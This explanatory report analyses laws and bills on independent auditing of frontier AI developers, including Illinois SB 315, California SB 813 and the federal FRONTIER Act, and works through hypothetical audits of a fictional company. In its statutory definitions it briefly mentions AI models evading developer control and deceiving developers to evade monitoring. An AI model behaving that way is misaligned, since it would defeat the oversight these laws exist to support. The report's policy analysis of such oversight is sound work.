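# Independent verification of frontier AI developers: what the laws and bills demand and how developers have reacted

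## What independent verification of AI developers means and which laws call for it

Independent verification of AI developers means that an outside body examines how a company building the most capable AI systems guards against catastrophe, so that regulators and the public need not rely on the company's own account. Two states have passed versions of this into law. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and California is setting up a voluntary scheme under which the state will recognise qualified assessors. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which would require the biggest companies to undergo continuing assessment by federally licensed bodies. An outside body that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI developers or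 their systems is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO).

### Frontier models, frontier developers and safety plans

Most of these laws apply only to the most powerful models, which they identify by the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad body of data so that it can do many different tasks. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would take about four months to reach the threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by splitting the training into stages. Illinois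 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figure.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so a bank that only uses one does not qualify. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, but the definition of "large" varies. Illinois sets the threshold at $500 million in annual gross revenue, according to the law firm Cooley. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two upper tiers, both measured over 36 months and including affiliates. A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development; for a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little could therefore be large under the federal bill and still fall below the Illinois threshold.

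The laws address catastrophic risk, and each sets its own thresholds for it. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Discrimination by a hiring tool would not qualify, however many people it affected.

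A developer's written account of how it identifies, measures and reduces such risk is its safety plan, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the plan has to explain:

- which capabilities would make a model dangerous, and how the developer tests for them;
- what safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
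- how it uses outside evaluators;
- how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and which anyone who copied them could use to run the model);
- how it responds to serious incidents, and who inside the company sees that all this happens.

The developer decides what to write under each of these headings. One company might treat a model as dangerous once it can help a trained biologist, another only once it can guide a beginner, and both would have completed the section on thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would limit this freedom somewhat, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for plans.

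### Disclosure laws and the objection to them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety plan and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes broadly the same duties and takes effect in January 2027, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Critical safety incidents are events such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model. The FRONTIER Act's definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, where this materially raises catastrophic risk. According to Cooley, both states also require developers to assess catastrophic risk and publish reports on their models, and the state attorney general enforces the law. California's law also protects whistleblowers, while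 New York's requires large developers to file registration-style disclosures and help fund the regulator.

Neither state requires an independent audit. The objection is that under a pure disclosure law, the same company chooses the danger threshold, designs and runs the test, interprets the result, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and writes the public account of the process. An attorney general can easily see that a plan is missing, but it is much harder to tell whether a company followed its plan, because the evidence is in internal records and usually comes out only through a whistleblower or an accident. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* presented outside assessment as the alternative to relying solely on developers to evaluate themselves. Some New York legislators have reached a similar view. A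 bill on the New York State Senate website would amend the state's law to provide for a "third party verifier", unaffiliated with the developer, to check the developer's compliance with its own plan. The bill went to committee.

Disclosure is still useful despite this objection. A published plan gives employees, journalists and prosecutors something to hold the company to, and without one an auditor would have nothing to audit. Verification isn't enough by itself either, because somebody has to act on what the verifier finds. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

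### Compliance, adequacy and certification

"Verification" covers three jobs. One is a **compliance audit**, in which the verifier checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan, so the developer sets the standard it is judged against.

In an **adequacy assessment**, the verifier judges whether the plan, if followed, reduces risk enough. The standard for that judgment has to come from outside the plan. The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, describes the task more simply as assessing whether the company has a framework that is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk when followed properly.

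**Certification** is a verifier's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. A product certificate covers a specific product, such as one version of a model or one application built on it.

A hypothetical company, Marlow Systems, shows how much the answers can differ. It has taken in $7 billion over three years and spent $12 billion on AI, which would make it a very large frontier developer. Its safety plan commits it to asking every new model 300 questions about biological weapons before release. If a model answers more than 60% correctly, Marlow holds it back until safeguards block the dangerous answers. The latest model scores 52%. Two executives sign the result, as the plan requires, and Marlow releases the model.

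A compliance auditor checks the records, confirms that staff tested the right version and that both signatures are there, and reports that Marlow complied.

An adequacy assessor reads the same plan and concludes that it would not reduce risk enough, even though Marlow followed it exactly. The questions test textbook knowledge, but an attacker may mostly need help when an experiment goes wrong. Nobody at Marlow can explain why the threshold is 60%. The plan also doesn't cover the copies of the model that Marlow's engineers run internally, which have wide access to the company's servers.

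Meanwhile a hospital group wants to buy an appointment-booking assistant built on the model. A certifier tests the assistant and finds that it meets a standard for protecting patient data. The certificate is accurate, but it doesn't cover the model's biological weapons risks.

Marlow could also have an excellent plan but fail the compliance audit. This would happen if its staff, rushing to meet a launch date, skipped the retest that the plan requires after a late round of fine-tuning. An IVO working under the FRONTIER Act would probably object too, because the bill has it assess governance and safeguards in practice as well as the written plan. The booking assistant would keep its certificate as long as it ran on the version that the certifier had tested.

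In the first version of the story, Marlow could truthfully advertise that independent experts had verified its compliance with its safety plan. Readers might take this to mean that the model was safe, but the experts had not assessed that.

### Which law demands which check

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year, starting in January 2028, to audit its compliance with the statute. Because the statute requires each developer to follow its own published plan, the audit also covers compliance with that plan. Cooley describes Illinois as the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

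The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require two of the checks. Large frontier developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also have to retain a licensed IVO for a continuing adequacy assessment. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and its sponsors have since begun to revise it. The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations of the same kind, an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targeted. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which state laws that are more protective would survive, according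 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full revised text had not appeared by the end of that month. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in the subject but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

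California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, makes verification voluntary for AI developers. Under section 8898.4(a)(3) of the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. The law places duties on organisations that seek designation as IVOs and on the state's Government Operations Agency, which has until January 2028 to work out how it will designate and suspend them. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The trade publication CIO Dive summarised it as establishing how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, a description that could be mistaken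 for an audit requirement.

The bill's history may have added to the confusion. Early drafts had private organisations certify AI models and applications, with legal benefits for the developers of certified products. The legislature dropped this and also changed what counts as an audit. A later draft had auditors check whether an AI system met minimum safety and security requirements, while the final text has them check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The exemption for developers covers only what SB 813 itself requires, so a later California statute could still make audits compulsory.

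A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

The status of Connecticut's HB 5222 and Virginia's paired bills, SB 384 and HB 797, is less certain. ISE Magazine reported that McNerney's office and Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, describe the California law as the first state framework of its kind. If they are right, neither Connecticut nor Virginia had enacted a comparable scheme by then. Connecticut's broad AI law of 2026, SB 5, is a separate measure.

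| Instrument | Status, early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Mandatory for developers? | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committees; revision under way | Large and very large frontier developers | Yes, if enacted | Large: compliance with the safety plan. Very large: also the adequacy of the plan and of risk management |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | Compliance with the statute, including the duty to follow the safety plan |
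| California SB 813 | Law; takes effect January 2027 | Organisations seeking designation as IVOs | No | Risks of AI systems; internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors | No audit duty identified | No check of its own; sets standards for auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enactment unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Virginia SB 384/HB 797 | Enactment unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

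## Audits of whether a developer follows its own safety plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its audit clause describes in detail how a compliance audit would work, and section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act uses much of the same wording.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its $500 million revenue threshold to the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large company would qualify. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first crosses the threshold, whichever is later. The Act takes effect in January 2027, and Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* lists audits among the measures arriving then, but developers have another year before they must publish a plan or hire an auditor.

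The duty to have a plan and the duty to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine. Because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires more than following the plan. The developer must also address every required topic in the plan, review it at least once a year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the plan. Even if a company followed its plan, the auditor could still find a violation, for example if the plan didn't cover protecting model weights.

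The Act's wording limits the audit to section 10, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor would look at incident response mainly because every plan has to describe it.

No state body licenses or approves the auditor. The Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no such experts on staff could qualify if it had contracted with outside ones. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These are still unsettled for frontier AI, and qualified auditors are scarce. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) suggests the state could help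 by issuing non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the results.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. For security, the developer may restrict note-taking, forbid copying or removing materials, and require the auditor to read them on its premises. An auditor under all of these rules would have little to consult after leaving, which could matter if the developer disputed a finding.

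The resulting report has to include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving the developer's procedures;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, meaning the routines a company uses to make sure that staff do what its policies require;
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
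- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". An auditor who finds that staff skipped one of forty required tests has to decide whether to report that as a material deviation, and two competent auditors might disagree.

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow.

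Officials who ask for the report under this clause also get the redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to obtain some unredacted copies by other means. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

A developer that fails to get the audit or to follow its own safety plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, and section 10 does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

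### Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would require annual audits of both large and very large developers because, as Rep. Trahan's office explains, each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The first audit would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualified, whichever was later.

Much of section 4(c) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives matches the Illinois text almost word for word. It has the same list of report contents, including the lead auditor's signature, and the same test of competence. It also bars shared financial interests and pay that depends on the results, and it gives the developer 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The two texts differ mostly in scope and enforcement.

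| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Everything in section 10, including whether the plan covers the required topics | Whether the developer complied with its published plan |
| What the auditor can see | All materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary, in good time |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
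| Who can enforce | State attorney general | U.S. Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Court orders to comply | None in the penalty section | Available |

Because the federal bill's penalty is daily, a developer that broke its plan for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The federal auditor would also have an explicit right to question employees and examine systems, while the Illinois clause mentions only "materials".

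The federal regulator would probably see more as well. Section 4(c) gives officials access to the redacted report, but a separate rule requires developers to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication, which appears to include audit reports.

The federal audit is narrower in one respect, because the auditor under section 4(c) only compares the developer's conduct with its plan. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, which lists the topics a plan must cover, and so can report that a plan omits one. Under the federal bill, officials would decide whether the plan met the bill's own requirements, or an IVO would for a very large developer. Section 4 also has no direct equivalent to the Illinois ban on misleading statements about compliance with the plan. The federal ban applies only to statements that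 a developer knowingly makes in the reports it publishes with its models.

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an earlier discussion draft that the sponsors circulated in June 2026, would have had a licensed IVO review both compliance with the law and the adequacy of the plan in a single "audit and assessment". The FRONTIER Act splits these jobs and no longer requires the compliance auditor to hold a federal licence. This makes it easier to find an auditor, but no official would check the auditor's competence beforehand.

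Section 4(c) may change again when the sponsors publish their revised text. If Congress passed an audit requirement, companies might not need two audits. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

### Earlier audit clauses in California and New York

Legislators had tried to require such audits before. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in California would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. California's 2025 law, SB 53, left out the audit requirement.

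New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause during negotiations. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the state "initially passed" a requirement similar to the Illinois one, but it was "quietly stripped" after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. The centre doesn't say which draft contained the clause or when it was removed.

### What an auditor would ask for

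Suppose a developer's plan deals with biological weapons in one sentence: "We test for biological misuse before release." The sentence sounds easy to check, but an auditor would need several kinds of record:

- a list of every model and version the company released during the year, with dates and the customers who received each one;
- the test records, showing which version staff tested, when, with what questions or tasks, and whether its safeguards were switched on;
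- the model's actual answers and the scores, as well as the summary that went to management;
- a log of every change that engineers made to the model between the test and the release;
- the emails, minutes or forms showing who saw the results and who approved the release.

The auditor would then list the tests, model changes and releases in date order. In a hypothetical case, staff test a model on 3 March and find nothing alarming. Engineers fine-tune it on 10 March to follow instructions better, and twenty paying customers get early access on 12 March. Staff test the new version on 28 March, and the developer releases it to the public on 2 April.

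Whether the company kept its promise depends on what "release" means, which the plan doesn't settle. The test on 28 March came in time for the public launch, but the twenty customers with early access received a version that nobody had tested. The Illinois Act defines "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party for use, but the company wrote "release". The auditor could look at how the company had used that word in earlier plans and internal instructions. A sensible report would describe the sequence of events and recommend that the company define the term.

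The company promised to run a test, but it didn't say what it would do if the model failed. If the model gave detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, the company could release it anyway and still have done what that sentence promised.

In Illinois the auditor could object on other grounds, because section 10 requires a plan to describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. If the rest of the plan covered neither, the auditor could report that the plan itself didn't meet the Act's requirements. An auditor under section 4(c) of the federal bill would find it harder to object, because that audit covers only compliance with the plan.

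The company could instead have written: "Before anyone outside the company gets access, staff will run our biology test on the exact version we intend to provide. If it scores above 40%, the head of safety will withhold access until safeguards bring the score below that level." The auditor could then check each part against the records, and the early access on 12 March would be a clear breach. The better-drafted plan exposes the company to a finding that would have been debatable under the vaguer one.

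Companies that want to pass will have to start keeping such records before the first audit. Cooley advises developers to document model evaluations, safety testing, risk assessments and incident responses consistently. It also advises them to consider early how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. Privilege could cause disputes, because a company might claim that a critical internal assessment was legal advice and refuse to hand it over.

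### Weak plans faithfully followed

The main objection to a compliance audit is that a developer can pass it with a weak plan, as the hypothetical Marlow Systems did. The company with the 40% threshold could raise it to 90%, follow the plan exactly and receive a clean report.

Audits could even make plans worse by giving companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since vague promises are harder to fault. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the Illinois law, points out that several developers already publish commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find a breach of that commitment, because the company would comply whether or not it consulted anyone.

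The developer can also loosen the plan without anyone's permission. Illinois only requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act's wording would let a company raise its threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have failed the old test, and publish the new plan at the end of the month. An auditor could report this sequence, but whether the release deviated from the plan would depend on which version applied on 2 March. The federal wording is a little firmer because section 4(c) measures compliance against the plan the developer has published.

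Supporters reply that the audit makes public promises enforceable. Most of the legal force comes from the Act's penalty for breaking a plan, which would exist without an auditor. The audit gives an attorney general evidence that would otherwise be missing, because the auditor sees the test records and the change log and must report any material deviation. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in enforcement actions or lawsuits.

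The ban on misleading statements adds to the pressure. A company can defend a false claim about its compliance by showing that it acted reasonably and in good faith in making it. That defence becomes much weaker once the company's own auditor has told it in writing that it skipped a test.

This part of the reply is convincing for specific promises. If a developer has said that it will test every version before giving outsiders access, an annual audit makes it considerably riskier to skip a test when a launch is running late. It may also help employees who wanted to run the test, since they can point out that an auditor will ask for the results. The audit's assessment of internal controls also has to cover whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have been given real authority, so an auditor could report that a head of safety had the job of stopping dangerous releases but no practical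 power to do so. That comes close to judging the quality of a company's risk management, although the audit still doesn't evaluate the thresholds or the tests.

The fines in Illinois are small for a large developer. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $14 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a first violation equals less than two hours of revenue. A company that expected to gain from launching a month early could easily decide to pay the fine. Bad publicity, worried customers and the use of the report in other lawsuits may well deter it more, but redactions could weaken those effects by hiding the details of what went wrong.

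The reply doesn't answer the objection about weak plans, because enforcing a weak plan doesn't make it stronger. The best defence of the Illinois approach is the more modest point that compliance with a plan is easier to audit than safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, so an auditor asked to judge the safeguards themselves would have no settled standard to apply. But an outsider can already check from the records whether staff ran a promised test. Publication also lets critics compare companies' thresholds, and the audits show whether each company applies its own.

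The centre nonetheless calls the Illinois audit a "relatively modest" first step and wants other states to set substantive standards for what a safety plan must achieve.

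## Licensed assessment of whether the safety plan is good enough

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act addresses whether a very large developer's safety plan and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough, which the Illinois audit does not assess. Under the July text from the U.S. House, a federally licensed IVO would assess this continuously and report in writing at least every six months.

The assessment also covers models that a company uses internally. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a close reading of the bill, explains that this matters because a laboratory's most capable model is usually one it hasn't released yet. Engineers may have been using it for months, with access to the company's own servers, before any customer sees it.

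### Which companies would need an IVO

A company would need an IVO if it had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Revenue from every line of business counts, so Google and Meta would pass the revenue threshold on advertising alone. The spending total covers AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company classifies them in its accounts. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running finished models for customers. A company that develops and runs models in the same data centre would have to split the cost between the two uses. Few companies publish such a split, so outsiders can only estimate who qualifies.

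The Canary Institute estimates that roughly five developers would qualify. The most likely are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists all five among the firms that the June draft's lower threshold would capture. xAI is the least certain, because its revenue total could depend on which of Elon Musk's other companies count as affiliates. The bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, so it is unclear whether direct ownership counts. The omission may be a drafting error. Microsoft and Amazon have more than enough revenue, but each would qualify only if it had trained a frontier model itself and spent $10 billion on development. It is also unclear whether money invested in another developer counts towards that total.

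A company has to pass both thresholds, so one that spends heavily but has no revenue wouldn't need a safety plan, an auditor or an IVO. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a loophole and wants either threshold to be enough. The Canary Institute had complained of a similar gap in the June draft. It named the gap after Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, had a valuation of $32 billion. The July bill would narrow the gap by requiring anyone who trains a frontier model to publish a report on it and report critical safety incidents.

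Under King's remedy, revenue alone would be enough to trigger the requirement, so a retailer with $5 billion in sales that trained a single frontier model would need an IVO, however little else it spent on AI. Using only the spending threshold would close the loophole without this problem.

King also objects that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but never lower it. If better algorithms allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, the model could fall outside the law. He suggests allowing the threshold to go down as well as up, and covering any model that scores high enough on official tests of dangerous capabilities.

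None of these duties would begin quickly. A very large developer would have to retain an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one with room for new clients, or within 90 days of qualifying as a very large developer, whichever was later. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first such licence followed on 1 June 2028, existing developers would have until 1 June 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first report might arrive around the end of that year. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence, so the duty to retain an IVO would never start if nobody suitable applied.

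### The legal test

The IVO has to apply the benefit-versus-risk test in section 2(1). A developer's mitigation is acceptable if it is "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

The simplest way to apply this is to multiply the size of each benefit by its probability, do the same for each possible catastrophe, assuming the safeguards are in place, and compare the totals.

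Take a hypothetical medical research model that experts expect to save 4,000 lives a year by speeding up drug development. With its current safeguards, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody will use it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

The expected benefit is four times as large, so the model passes. Suppose a cheap screening system would cut the chance of an epidemic to 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss to 10 lives a year. The developer could leave it out and still pass, because the existing safeguards satisfy the test. British workplace safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which would normally mean installing the screening system.

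The test also allows more risk from a more useful model, with no limit on the risk that a large enough benefit can justify. A model that saves 4,000 lives a year passes if the annual chance of the epidemic is below 1 in 250, and the threshold rises to 1 in 25 if the model saves 40,000.

The result can depend on what the benefits are compared with. If the developer's previous model already saves 3,500 of the 4,000 lives, the new one adds only 500, which is less than the expected loss of 1,000. The definition refers to the model's anticipated benefits but doesn't specify whether this means the total or the improvement. It also doesn't limit what counts as a benefit, so time saved on office work could be included, while ordinary fraud committed with the model's help would count as a harm only if it contributed to a catastrophe.

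The definition allows but doesn't require an IVO to treat "outweigh" as more than a comparison of averages. The IVO could give extra weight to irreversible disasters, or refuse to accept more than a certain chance of one, whatever the benefits.

It isn't obvious who could measure the benefits or the risks. The developer knows most about how customers use its model, but it has an interest in a high estimate of the benefits. Health researchers could check a claim about drug development, although a general-purpose model has thousands of other uses. Specialists can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen. Such tests don't show how many people would try to use that help, or how many would succeed. An IVO could hire specialist subcontractors for any of this work, but it would remain responsible for the result.

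In the epidemic example, one competent expert might put the annual chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would be 10,000 lives on the first estimate, so the model would fail, and 100 lives on the second, so it would pass. An IVO could make the job easier by asking only whether it was confident that the chance was below the break-even point of 1 in 250. It would then not have to give a falsely precise figure for the risk, though the break-even point still depends on an estimate of the benefits.

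The Department of Commerce would decide much of what the standard means in practice. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would approve them and set minimum requirements for assessments. King considers this flexibility the bill's greatest strength, because technical standards that suit today's models would soon go out of date. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, to supply shared methods of measurement. The pace of change is a good reason to keep test questions and scores out of the statute, but a weaker reason to leave open how much risk of mass death a benefit can justify, because that is a political choice that better technology won't settle.

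### One assessment from start to finish

Marlow Systems, the hypothetical company from the first section, had a biology test of textbook questions, a 60% threshold that nobody could explain, and a plan that did not cover internal copies of the model. Suppose its IVO finishes an assessment on 1 October.

| Date | Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and Marlow at the same time |
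| 15 October | 14 | Last day for Marlow to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 22 October | 21 | Last day for the IVO's signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate, if Marlow replied on 15 October |
| 31 October | 30 | Last day for Marlow to send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |
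| 1 April | | Last day for the IVO's next regular report |

The IVO has seven days from receiving Marlow's reply to give its opinion. If Marlow answered on 8 October, the opinion would be due on 15 October. Sending the report to both recipients at once makes it harder for a company to soften the findings before the government sees them, although the bill doesn't forbid an IVO from showing its client an earlier draft.

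The report must describe the methods, the materials reviewed, any limits on the IVO's access, every weakness found and the corrections needed. The IVO's lead partner signs it, certifying among other things that it is accurate and omits nothing material. In this case the IVO recommends that Marlow add practical laboratory problems to its biology test, lower the 60% threshold, and restrict the internal copies' server access. Marlow agrees to change the test by December and to restrict server access by the end of October, but it refuses to lower the threshold. The IVO replies that the two agreed changes are adequate but the threshold is still too high.

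Marlow's post-assessment report must include the IVO's opinion, but that report goes only to the Under Secretary. The duty to publish covers the IVO's original report and a summary of it. Readers would therefore learn on 31 October that the IVO wanted a lower threshold, but the bill doesn't require Marlow to tell them that it refused. Freedom of information requests probably wouldn't help, because the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the government.

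Marlow may redact its published copy on much the same grounds as it may redact a compliance audit report. If the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks Marlow has removed too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. The Under Secretary must do so within 30 days.

If something changes before April, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its own actions is no longer accurate. Suppose the IVO discovers on 12 November that Marlow's engineers have restored the server access they removed in October. Its supplemental report is due by 19 November. If each side then takes all the time it has, Marlow replies on 26 November, the IVO gives its opinion on 3 December,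 and Marlow must send both the opinion and its own response to the Under Secretary by 10 December.

The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether a developer has made recommended corrections, or follow a significant change in risk. Together, these provisions would give the government fairly current information about a handful of companies. Under the Illinois law, officials would instead receive a redacted copy of a yearly audit report.

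### Imminent risk and emergency orders

If the IVO determines that a model fails the legal test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The 72 hours begin when the IVO makes that determination, which may come some time after it first sees the evidence.

Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model. An order can be narrow, such as a ban on one type of customer or on operating the model without a particular safeguard. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs.

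The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding on the current facts.

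If the Secretary served a provisional order on Marlow on 25 November, the company would have until 5 December to apply for a hearing. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application, and show that adequate evidence supported the order. If Marlow applied on the last day and the decision came on 4 January, the Secretary would have until 9 January to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order issued that day would run until 9 April. No court could block the provisional order except on constitutional grounds, but Marlow could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

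Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. Anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The emergency power applies to every frontier developer, but only IVOs have a duty to refer, so that duty covers only the very large companies. The Canary Institute points out that incident reports about smaller developers would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on. The Secretary would have no duty to act on anything they received. The Canary Institute also notes that the bill provides no money for the system and puts it under an official whom the Secretary appoints without Senate confirmation.

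Section 8 would also be the only way for the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but if the Secretary declined to act, no other official could restrict a model on that ground.

### Recommendations that a developer declines

Most weaknesses an IVO finds will not be emergencies. Marlow's 60% threshold is an example, and the July text appears to let the company keep it.

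Section 5(p) lists what a very large developer can be fined for, at up to $1 million per violation per day:

- failing to retain an IVO or give it access;
- failing to reply to its reports or send the required responses to the Under Secretary;
- failing to obtain an extra assessment that the Under Secretary has ordered;
- failing to publish the assessment report;
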